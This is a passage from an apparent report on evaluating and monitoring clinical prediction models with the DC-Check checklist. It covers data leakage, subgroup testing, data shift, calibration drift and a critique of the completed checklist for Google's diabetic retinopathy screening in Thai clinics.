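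These rules can conflict. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) split hospital admissions by date, then removed patients from the later sets if they also appeared in training. This stops the model from recognising patients, but those who keep returning to hospital are often sicker, so the remaining test patients may be healthier than those on the ward. Kapoor and Narayanan count overlap between the sets as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same overlap. A hospital that will use its model on returning patients can reasonably include some in the test set, as long as it reports the results for new patients separately.

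### Leakage and the model info sheet

Kapoor and Narayanan define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship is absent from the population the researchers want to make claims about, so test results usually overstate the model's performance. This definition is somewhat broader than the usual one because it also covers unrepresentative test sets. They found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that documented leakage in 294 studies. They call this count a lower bound, and it can't be used to estimate how common leakage is because they didn't draw a systematic sample.

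Their eight types fall into three groups:

- **The training and test data are not cleanly separate** (four types). The researchers have no test set, pre-process both sets together, choose variables using both, or leave duplicates that end up on both sides. Filling in missing values with an average over all patients belongs here.
- **The model uses a variable it shouldn't have** (one type). One study predicted high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
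- **The test set comes from the wrong population** (three types). It contains data from before the training period, depends on the training set through shared patients, or is a biased selection. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Question 9 covers much of the first and third groups but does not address illegitimate variables, and Ramadan and colleagues show how much such variables can matter. Hospitals finalise the diagnostic codes for a stay after discharge, largely for billing. The researchers trained three ordinary models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using the records of 180,640 patients. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also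 used the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because doctors record such a minor injury when the patient has nothing more serious.

The researchers had split their data by date and by patient, so a team could answer question 9 very well and still have a model that uses the code for brain death to predict death. Of 92 published studies that used the same family of public databases to predict an event during a hospital stay, 37 made the same mistake of using codes from that stay. The databases' documentation warns against this, so the information was available, as the children's ages were in the description of the paediatric X-rays.

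The model info sheet that Kapoor and Narayanan propose is a better defence. Researchers answer its 21 questions and submit the answers with their paper. They have to argue that the test data was kept separate from the training data at every step, that every variable is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. Ticking a box isn't enough, although one argument can cover a whole set of variables. A team predicting deaths 24 hours after admission might argue that each laboratory result was already in the record by then and that all diagnostic codes came from earlier stays.

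Ramadan and colleagues recommend much the same work. The team first fixes the moment of prediction, then uses the time the record system stored each variable to establish when it became available. Other labels can mislead; for example, many records carry a "present on admission" flag, but coders add it after they have assigned the codes.

There is little evidence that the info sheet itself helps. Kapoor and Narayanan applied it to four papers on predicting civil wars and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in all four. But they had already found the leakage by going through the code, so the exercise doesn't show that the original researchers would have noticed it while filling in the sheet. They also concede that nobody can verify a completed sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may falsely reassure a reviewer.

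### Testing beyond the average

Question 10 covers the choice of metrics, performance beyond the average, and stress tests. It targets the single impressive number.

A model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% has a positive predictive value of 68% on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 31% in a clinic where 5% have it:

$$\frac{0.85\times0.20}{0.85\times0.20+0.10\times0.80}=68\%,\qquad\frac{0.85\times0.05}{0.85\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx31\%.$$

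DC-Check's appendix misleadingly lists both AUC and F1 as robust to imbalance. Here, the AUC can stay the same while F1 drops from 0.76 to 0.45. The team should therefore report the expected number of true and false alarms at its intended threshold and the clinic's actual prevalence.

Average scores can also hide worse performance in some groups of patients. In Subasri and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory disease and 0.77 for those with cancer. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive-care model that predicted respiratory failure with an AUC of 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. Seedat and colleagues also worry about groups that nobody has defined, such as patients with a particular combination of age and illness. They list clustering methods for finding these groups.

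The question doesn't address how imprecise results are for small groups. If a model catches 17 of the 20 sick patients in a group, its sensitivity there is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. A table of subgroup results is therefore of little use without the number of sick patients in each row. If a group has only a handful, the team should record the model's sensitivity for that group as unknown.

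A stress test deliberately changes the conditions to see what happens to a model's predictions. For a hospital model, this might mean blurring the scans or deleting the blood results that tend to arrive late. The fire team instead compared the risk scores for different types of property with what experts already believed, and found that they agreed. That is a sensible check, but it is weaker than a stress test and would miss any mistake the experts shared.

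### Three kinds of data shift

Question 11 is whether the team is monitoring the model. Seedat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. Let $X$ be the patient data the model receives and $Y$ the outcome.

- **Covariate shift:** $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. A hospital starts admitting more people from nursing homes. An 85-year-old with given blood results is as likely to die as before, but there are more 85-year-olds.
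- **Label shift:** $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. In a bad winter more patients have influenza, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.
- **Concept drift:** $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same. A new treatment arrives, and patients who come in with the same blood results as before die less often.

The middle definition can mislead, because under label shift $P(Y\mid X)$ generally changes too. By Bayes' rule,

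$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)},$$

so when a disease becomes rarer, the same symptoms are weaker evidence of it. The drop from 68% to 31% is an example. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, cite a real one, in which acute kidney injury became less common over the years and a model's false alarms increased.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the prevalence has changed, the team can multiply each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. If prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053, a factor of 0.21, and a predicted risk of 68% becomes 31% without retraining. With concept drift, the team needs new outcomes to learn the new relationship. In practice the three occur together. Covid-19, for example, changed who came to hospital, how many died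 and how doctors treated them.

### Monitoring when outcomes come late

The obvious way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what happened. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual practice as only occasional manual checks of average performance by clinicians. Outcomes may also be recorded late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes reached the record one to three days after a prediction of transfer to intensive care, but two to eight weeks after a prediction about a diagnosis. Some outcomes are never recorded, because the patient goes to another hospital or nobody orders the confirming test.

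In the meantime the team can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Input checks count missing values, impossible values and late results, and compare incoming patients with the training data. Output checks track the share of patients the model flags and the average risk it predicts. For laboratory models, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) adds a check on how often staff override the model, which can reveal problems that input statistics would miss.

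When outcomes do arrive, Kopanitsa's results suggest checking calibration as well as the AUC. Analysts often measure calibration by fitting

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=a+b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk. If the predictions are right, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. The four models stayed the same throughout, as did their thresholds, but their performance did not. Each cell gives the figure at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that:

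| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's intercept ended at −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 80% by then corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%. Someone monitoring only the AUC for the first six months would have seen a change of 0.01.

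Calibration worsened as more inputs went missing or arrived late, especially recent vital signs and pending laboratory results in systems A and B. Changes in patient demographics had little relation to the decline. Kopanitsa concludes that missing and late inputs can serve as an early warning, which seems reasonable, though these are associations in four systems at one organisation. The conclusion that calibration declines first fits system D less well than the others, because its AUC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months and went on to fall the most of the four.

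#### Choosing a time window

Choosing the period for a monitoring figure involves a trade-off between random variation and delay. Suppose a ward admits 20 patients a day and the model normally flags 25% of them. The share flagged in a single day can vary by chance by 19 percentage points either way. Over 14 days the margin is 5 points, and over 90 days it is 2. A one-day window therefore misses most real changes, while a 90-day window detects small ones, but only after they have affected patients for weeks.

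Subasri and colleagues chose a 14-day window, close to the average length of stay, and moved it forward a day at a time. They detected no shift when they compared the whole Covid-19 pandemic period with earlier data, but with the moving window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

An alternative is to let small deviations add up. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates a running total each period:

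$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest figure, $\mu$ is the expected figure and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit. If the expected share of flagged patients is 25%, the allowance is 1 point and the limit is 6, a share that settles at 28% adds 2 points to the total each fortnight. No single fortnight looks unusual, but the total goes 2, 4, 6, 8 and the monitor raises an alarm in the fourth fortnight. *A global log for medical AI* applied this method to the gap in AUC between men and women, in 18-day periods.

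More frequent checks also mean more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will raise about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 monitoring studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) list the resulting alert fatigue among the main complaints of people who run these systems.

Even a correct alarm may not matter. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, distinguishes shifts that a test can detect, shifts that affect information the model uses, and shifts that make the model worse. A new scanner may alter every image without affecting the model's predictions. Conversely, the model's outputs can look stable while it is failing one group of patients. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the AUC for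 patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which might have looked like a bigger change.

A thorough answer to question 11 includes the quantities the team monitors, the window, the alarm limit, the expected number of false alarms and how long each outcome takes to arrive. The fire team replied that it had no monitoring because it retrained the model weekly.

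### When treatment hides the outcome

An alert is meant to prompt action, and if that action succeeds, it prevents the event that would have shown the alert was correct. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) work out how this affects a tool's measured performance in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

Of 1,000 patients on the ward from the earlier example, 200 will deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 170 of them and 80 others, so its positive predictive value is 68% and its sensitivity is 85%. If doctors treat everyone who is flagged, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, only 85 of the 250 flagged patients get worse, and the positive predictive value appears to be 34%. The 30 patients the model missed still deteriorate, so its sensitivity appears to be 85 out of 115, or 74%. The model is as good as before, but a more effective treatment would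 make it look even worse. A team that took these figures at face value might switch off a model that was helping patients.

A prediction can also appear correct because doctors acted on it. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. When they die, the prediction looks right whether or not it was. A team that doesn't know how doctors responded to the predictions can't tell from the outcomes which way its figures are wrong. The patients System A flagged may have done better than predicted because the model was out of date or because the ward team reached them in time.

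One remedy is to withhold the output for a random sample of patients and measure performance in them. This gives a clean answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out the ethical difficulty once doctors have come to rely on the alerts. Their own method estimates how many events the alerts prevented and adds them back. If $A$ is an alert, $D$ a deterioration and $\Delta$ the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model caused, then

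$$\text{true PPV}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{\Delta}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, 85 prevented cases per 1,000 patients make $\Delta=-0.085$, and $0.34+0.085/0.25$ gives back the original 68%. Finding $\Delta$ is hard because it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. There must be no unrecorded reason why some patients got the treatment and others didn't, and nobody can confirm this from the records. The method also assumes a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient, and doctors who respond only to alerts. So far it has worked in simulations.

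Alerts can also change a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* found that staff ordered laboratory tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after an intensive-care alarm, compared with 60% of comparison periods. The patients may have been getting worse, which would prompt both the alarm and the tests. But if the alarms caused some of the testing, the model was changing its own later inputs, and an input check could register that as a shift.

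DC-Check has no prompt on any of this under question 11. Its warning about feedback loops under question 1 comes closest, but that concerns future training data.

### Responding to a shift

Question 12 is whether the team has mechanisms to deal with a shift once it finds one. Its prompts cover when to update the model, whether failures produce useful feedback, whether the team can tell one kind of shift from another, and whether failures lead to better datasets. For the last prompt, the appendix gives no example tools, only the note "Tools needed".

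The fire team used a program that fetched the latest data every Saturday, retrained the model and replaced the risk scores. This keeps a model current, but if a data source changes its format on Friday, the new model will learn the error on Saturday. Leest and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a shopping website whose visits from young users suddenly drop. The right response is to wait if the cause is an advertising campaign, retrain if behaviour has really changed, and repair the data feed if it is broken. The statistical alarm looks the same in all three cases, so in a hospital somebody has to find the cause, for example by ringing the laboratory.

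When retraining is appropriate, it can be triggered by a detected shift or done at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues compared the two in a simulation on past records and found that updating the model after a detected shift worked better. Using about 60 days of recent data gave the best results, while longer periods made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier. They expect the best settings to differ elsewhere.

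Li and Plebani add recommendations on version control that DC-Check's prompts leave out. Teams should lock each version in clinical use and record it with the data and software behind it, and they should reassess their performance claims after any retraining, new threshold or change to the inputs. To answer question 12 specifically, a team would state who investigates, which causes they rule out before retraining, and what test a new version has to pass.

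### Tools for trust

Question 13 is whether the team has "incorporated tools to engender model trust". It is aimed at cases where a model makes a confident prediction about a patient it isn't suited to assess.

Uncertainty estimates are the first kind of tool. One method in the appendix, conformal prediction, can be fairly simple. The team takes 1,000 patients the model was not trained on and records the probability it gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. Suppose this was at least 30% for 900 of them. For a new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis with a probability of 30% or more. A list with one diagnosis is a usable answer, but a doctor should decide if there are two or more. The list will contain the correct diagnosis for roughly 90% of new patients, provided that they resemble the 1,000. That figure is an average, so in a hospital where one patient in seven is a child,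 it could be 95% for adults and 60% for children. Hospitals would most want the guarantee when the data shift, but it no longer holds then.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs addresses part of that problem. For example, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary chest X-rays will rebuild a picture of a knee badly, and the system can use that error to reject the picture. A retinal screening system in Thailand rejected blurred photographs on a similar principle. Seedat and colleagues note that a patient whose data look entirely familiar can still belong to a group for which the model is unreliable, so this check doesn't replace subgroup testing.

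Explanations, the third kind, usually show which inputs contributed most to a prediction. They can reveal that a model relies on a discharge code. Li and Plebani caution that explaining one prediction is far from understanding how the model behaves, and that it doesn't establish causes. The fire team had such importance scores but no uncertainty estimates and no check for unfamiliar inputs.

The wording of question 13 is a little unfortunate, because more trust isn't always desirable. Challen and colleagues worry about clinicians trusting a system too much. They cite research in which people were least likely to catch a machine's errors when it had usually been reliable, when they had several tasks at once, or when they were near the end of a shift. A persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction could make the error even harder to catch. The team should therefore show that clinicians spot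 more of the model's errors with the tool than without it.

### What the questions leave out

Challen and colleagues wrote 14 quality-control questions for clinical safety staff and developers nearly four years before DC-Check appeared. Comparing the two lists shows what engineers and clinicians each tend to overlook.

| Topic | DC-Check, questions 9–13 | Challen and colleagues' 14 questions |
|---|---|---|
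| Calibration | No question | No direct question; one on estimates of confidence |
| Cost of different errors | Only through the choice of metric | Does the system "err on the side of caution"? |
| Clinical usefulness | No question | No question |
| Workflow | No question | How do clinicians learn how certain a prediction is? |
| Effect on medical practice | No question | What existing practice does the system reinforce? |
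| Who acts on an alarm | No question | No question |
| When to switch off | No question | No question |

DC-Check is stronger on splits, subgroups and how to update a model. Some of its gaps are deliberate, since Seedat and colleagues chose not to cover infrastructure. But a hospital that received good answers to all thirteen questions would still lack several things it needs.

Calibration is the most surprising omission, because it is part of an engineer's work. Suppose dermatologists regard missing a melanoma as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They should then biopsy any lesion with a risk above 1 in 20, or 5%. This rule works only if about 5% of the lesions with a predicted risk of 5% are melanomas. The metrics in DC-Check's appendix include AUC and F1, but no measure of calibration.

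Clinical usefulness is harder to test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proves that a model can predict an event perfectly, and well in advance, but only after the clinicians have already recognised the danger. Let $t_{AI}$ be the time of the alert, $t_r$ the time at which the doctor recognises the problem and $t_E$ the time of the event. Then

$$t_E-t_{AI}=(t_r-t_{AI})+(t_E-t_r).$$

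A model can pick up signs that a doctor is already worried, such as a run of new blood tests, and send its alert only after that. If the doctor becomes worried at 10:00, the alert comes at 11:00 and the patient goes to intensive care at 18:00, the usual measure counts the alert as seven hours early, even though it came an hour after the doctor became worried. *A global log for medical AI* found that its intensive-care model partly relied on such signs. A team can check for this problem by comparing alert times with the first sign in the record that staff were worried. To find out whether the alerts help, Challen and colleagues recommend comparing the system with existing tools, ideally in a randomised trial, but this advice appears in their text and not among their 14 questions.

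Neither list specifies who is responsible. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work, with developers tracking drift and system stability and the hospital checking that the tool is safe in its clinical workflow. This seems sensible, but an alarm about missing blood results could belong to either, and each may assume the other is dealing with it. The title of an interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, describes this problem well. The remedy is a named person, a deputy for weekends and a time limit for responding.

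That person also needs the authority to turn the model off. Question 12 covers repairing or updating a model, on the assumption that it keeps running meanwhile. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for "stop rules" and clear ownership. Such a rule might suspend the alerts if more than a fifth of the blood results are missing for a day, or if sensitivity in any large subgroup falls below an agreed floor. Before the model goes live, the hospital has to write the rule and decide what staff will use if the model is turned off, since some of them may by then have stopped doing the check it replaced.

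## A completed checklist for a retinal screening system

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early, so most guidelines recommend yearly screening for people with diabetes. In 2016 a team led by Google researchers published a model that detects it in photographs of the eye. Google later tried a system of this kind in Thai clinics, where it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Seedat and colleagues use this project as their second worked example of DC-Check, and their only medical one. They completed the checklist themselves in 2022, citing one published paper on the model and another on the Thai clinics.

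### What the form records

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes the model, which was built to detect *referable* retinopathy, meaning retinopathy of at least moderate severity or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. Yearly screening is no longer enough for patients with either.

The answers about data are fairly complete. The development set had 128,175 images from three Indian eye hospitals and EyePACS, an American screening programme. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the images, with three to seven grades per image. The developers excluded 117 images because their software couldn't find the circular outline of the photographed retina.

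They split the development set at random, using 80% for training and 20% for tuning. They then tested the model on two other sets, which the form lists under question 1 without giving the results:

| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | American screening sites, 2015 | Three French hospitals, 2005–2010 |
| Images | 9,963 | 1,748 |
| Images that graders judged fully gradable | 88.4% | 99.8% |
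| AUC | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Sensitivity at the screening threshold | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| Specificity at the screening threshold | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The answer to question 9 describes only the random 80–20 split, not whether photographs of a patient's two eyes were kept on the same side of it. If they weren't, the tuning results may have overstated the system's performance, but the results in the table come from separate patients.

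Later answers expose several gaps:

- The developers optimised average performance and not performance by subgroup.
- They followed the model's performance during a study in Thailand but had no automated monitoring.
- They had no pipeline for retraining the model, manual or automated.
- They provided no assessment of bias or fairness, no uncertainty estimates and no explanations of individual predictions.

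A hospital could take this list into a meeting with the supplier, but it would need to ask about each item because Seedat and colleagues were summarising two papers by other people. A "no" may mean that Google didn't do something, or only that neither paper mentions it. Seedat and colleagues also write "we" in places, as if the developers were answering.

The answer on subgroups is also weaker than it looks, because the subgroups it lists are the grades of retinopathy. A clinic doesn't know a patient's grade until somebody has read the photograph, so it can't use the grades to decide which patients the model suits. Subgroups by age, sex or type of camera would be more useful. Gulshan and colleagues had age and sex for 84,734 development images, about two thirds of the total, so some comparison by age and sex was possible. The form's answer to question 10 lists separate tests by image quality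 and by whether staff had dilated the patient's pupils, which are closer to what a clinic needs to know.

### Mistakes in the form

Seedat and colleagues' answer about dataset updates is almost certainly wrong. The DC-Check question is whether system failures lead to updates of the dataset. They replied that "the dataset is updated weekly", and that this would help to fix problems even though failures don't inform the updates. The same sentence appears in the unrelated example on fire risk in Pittsburgh, where it is true because the fire team fetched new data every Saturday. Gulshan and colleagues used a fixed collection of photographs that doctors graded between May and December 2015. Updating it weekly would have required several ophthalmologists to grade new photographs every week. It would also have had little purpose, because an answer a few lines earlier states that there was no retraining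 pipeline.

The most likely explanation is that someone wrote the second form by editing the first. Several other answers are identical in both, including those on average performance, the type of data shift and access to data. These answers may well be true of both projects, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone checked them.

The numbering is also inconsistent. The last three questions are numbered 11, 12 and 13 in the main text and the tables of tools, but 11, 13 and 14 in both completed forms, perhaps because an earlier draft had an extra question. This is a small fault, but a hospital that compared suppliers' forms by question number could file an answer about data shift under trust.

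A comparison with the 2016 paper shows two more errors. Seedat and colleagues give the share of development images with moderate retinopathy as 15.1%, when it was 20.6%. They presumably took the figure from the wrong cell of a table, since 15.1% is the share with *mild* retinopathy in Messidor-2. The form also omits proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and its four percentages add up to only 90.9%. The other error is in the answer on data quality, which explains "referable" as "of good quality", a mistake an eye doctor would have spotted immediately.

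In answering question 8, on label noise, Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that graders may disagree, but conclude that quality control removed the need to deal with this in training. Yet all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the EyePACS-1 images that the majority classed as referable. A more useful answer would have included Gulshan and colleagues' tests of how the number of grades affected the results. More grades for each training image brought no improvement. But when they scored the model against a single grade for each tuning image, instead of an average of 4.5, its measured performance fell by 36%. They concluded that extra grading is most useful for the images used for evaluation.

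None of these mistakes harmed a patient. Still, DC-Check includes this example to show others how to complete the checklist, and whoever completed it had the original paper to check against. DC-Check doesn't require a source for each answer, the date, the name of the person who answered or a second reader. Any of these might have helped someone catch the mistake about the weekly update. A busy team that starts from its last project's form could easily make the same mistake, and outsiders would have less chance of finding it.

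### The field study in Thailand

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy each year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 4.5 million such patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the images elsewhere for a specialist to read.

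*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the new system. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. They usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the ophthalmologist replied one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious images by instant message and usually heard back within days. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks, while the new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Nurses hoped it would also teach them to grade images and help them convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

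In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran alongside. This design is good for finding out how a system fails in daily work, but it can't show whether patients fared better with the system, because it had no comparison group and didn't track patients' sight.

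The system sped up screening when it worked. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses found the rejections frustrating when they thought the eye was healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and staff had screened only ten in the first two hours.

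Meeting the 60% target nationally means screening 2.7 million people a year. If a fifth of them needed a specialist appointment because the system rejected a poor photograph, that would add 540,000 appointments a year.

Seedat and colleagues attribute the problem to covariate shift, a change in the model's inputs, because images were worse in the clinics than in development. That is probably part of the explanation, but the developers also had many poor images. Graders assessed the quality of 69,598 development images and judged only 75.1% fully gradable. The graders' standard may differ from the system's automatic threshold, so the rates in development and in the clinics aren't directly comparable.

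The test results were a poorer guide to what happened in Thailand than the training data. Gulshan and colleagues calculated the AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990 using only fully gradable images. On EyePACS-1 they also ran a harder test, in which the model had to flag ungradable images as well as disease. The AUC fell to 0.974, and specificity at the screening threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The model therefore wrongly flagged 16% of the images that needed no flag, up from 6.6%. The completed form omits these harder-test figures, although they were available more than three years before the Thai study appeared and are more relevant to a busy clinic than the headline AUC.

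Seedat and colleagues even count the rejections as a strength. Under the question on trust, they answer "yes" to whether the system handles unfamiliar inputs, explaining that for safety it rejects an image with a little blur or a dark area "even if it could make a strong prediction". This protects patients from some wrong results, but the form doesn't give the share of images rejected or what happened to the patients whose images were rejected.

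### Problems inside and outside the checklist

Only some of the difficulties in Thailand fall under a DC-Check question.

| Problem in the clinics | Relevant DC-Check question | Answer in the completed form |
|---|---|---|
| Many images below the quality threshold | 6, on anticipated use, and 13, on unfamiliar inputs | A shift is likely in other countries; the system rejects poor images |
| Poor lighting | 10, on stress tests | Tests by image quality and pupil dilation |
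| Nurses retaking rejected photographs | Partly 12, on useful feedback after a failure | The system gives feedback on low-quality images |
| Slow internet connections | None | None |
| Travel to another clinic after a rejection | None | None |

The checklist succeeds most clearly on lighting, because Seedat and colleagues give it as an example of a condition to vary in a stress test. A team that followed this suggestion would have tested the system on photographs from ordinary clinics before relying on it there.

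Question 6 also points in the right direction, but the form's answer, which lists Thailand as a place where external validation was needed, was out of date by 2022. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked at Google or in Thai hospitals, had already compared a deep-learning system with human graders in a nationwide screening programme in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Such a comparison can show how well a model grades a photograph, but not whether the photograph takes too long to upload or whether the patient can reach the next clinic.

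The feedback prompt is of limited help, because a nurse who is told that an image is too dark may not have the darker room or better camera needed to fix it.

To reduce unnecessary referrals, the researchers stopped automatically referring patients with ungradable images and instead had eye specialists review those images together with the patients' medical records. Beede reports that this helped ensure that referrals were necessary and reduced needless travel. The new procedure made rejected photographs less burdensome for patients without requiring any change to the model. A team working only through the data questions would probably have tried to collect more poor-quality photographs and retrain the model, which might also have helped but would have taken longer.

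### The system since 2020

The results from 2016 and 2020 are now old. A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The dates suggest it may be the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork rather than a new trial of an improved procedure. The system gave its results immediately, and regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. It detected 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was almost the same for both.

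So the system could read photographs well in the country where it had caused so many problems. The study also found that 31.5% of patients needed a referral, but this figure combines eye disease, ungradable images and low vision, so it can't be compared with the earlier rejection rate. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, described several of the system's advantages as "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their follow-up appointment.

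*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. A report in the newspaper 北京日报, *人工智能辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), describes the study as a randomised controlled trial and adds that AI shortened the time between screening and the specialist visit. Attendance is a much closer measure of patient benefit than AUC, though it doesn't show that sight was saved. The trial provides evidence for AI-supported screening but not for any checklist.

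In 2018, Google's system, ARDA, received the CE mark needed for sale in Europe. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the model has provided over one million screenings through partners in India, Thailand and Australia, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three retinal screening systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and Google's is not among them.

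Researchers have also done some work on monitoring after release, one of the gaps in the form. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) evaluated ARDA after deployment at Aravind Eye Hospital, using about 1% of its photographs. They noted that there was little published data on how such algorithms perform in clinical use. Regrading a sample takes less expert time than regrading everything, but the estimates are imprecise for rare conditions. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 patients and regrades 1,000, of whom 50 have severe disease. If the model caught 45 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. A sample of this size could reveal a serious decline across the hospital, but would be unlikely to reveal one at a single small clinic.

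Google's own lessons overlap with DC-Check. Its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* recommends training on data that reflect real conditions, validating in real clinics and monitoring performance after launch. It also recommends designing the system around the people who use it, which DC-Check leaves out. The overlap is decent support for the relevance of DC-Check's questions, since people who had deployed a system arrived at several of the same concerns. But they did so through years of deployment, and nobody knows how many of those concerns they would have acted on if they had read them on a checklist in 2016.

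### Completing a form after the fact

Seedat and colleagues knew about the problems in Thailand when they completed the form, and mention them in their introduction. Once a failure is public, it is easy to find the question that points to it. In 2016 the developers could have answered question 6 confidently. They had images from hundreds of clinics in three countries, taken with several types of camera, and had sought this variety partly so that the model wouldn't rely on quirks of the equipment. They also suggested adding data from new clinics and called for research on whether the model was feasible in clinical settings. They had already thought about the issue without a checklist, but they lacked a description of the rooms, connections and referral routes in Thailand, which Beede and colleagues got by going there.

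The choice of example also limits the evidence, because gaps in the checklist for a well-known failure look important even though successful systems may have just as many. This system had no reported fairness assessment, uncertainty estimates or automated monitoring, yet it graded sight-threatening disease about as well as specialists did. The missing fairness assessment could matter a great deal to a group of patients whose results are hidden by the average, but it doesn't explain the rejected photographs or the slow connections.

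The example shows that someone can answer most of DC-Check's questions about a real clinical system from two papers, and that the completed checklist makes missing monitoring and retraining easy to see. It can't show that a team would have filled in the checklist honestly before release, noticed the same gaps or spent money on closing them. To test that, teams would have to complete and date checklists before deployment, and the sample would have to include both systems that later do well and systems that fail. People who don't know the results could then use the checklists to predict which systems would have trouble, and where.

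The van der Schaar Lab's *DC-Check Resources* page has two case studies and a blank template that teams could use for this. The lab asks anyone who uses the checklist to let it know.

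## Case histories of hospital prediction models

Nurses in the Thai clinics photographed eyes to look for disease. Models that predict sepsis or sudden deterioration instead use the hospital record, which staff write while treating the patient. That record partly reflects what the doctors suspect, and it changes whenever the laboratory or the ward changes its routine. Three well-documented examples are a commercial sepsis model, a warning system for one hospital service in Toronto, and a children's hospital's programme for building many models.

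### The Epic sepsis model

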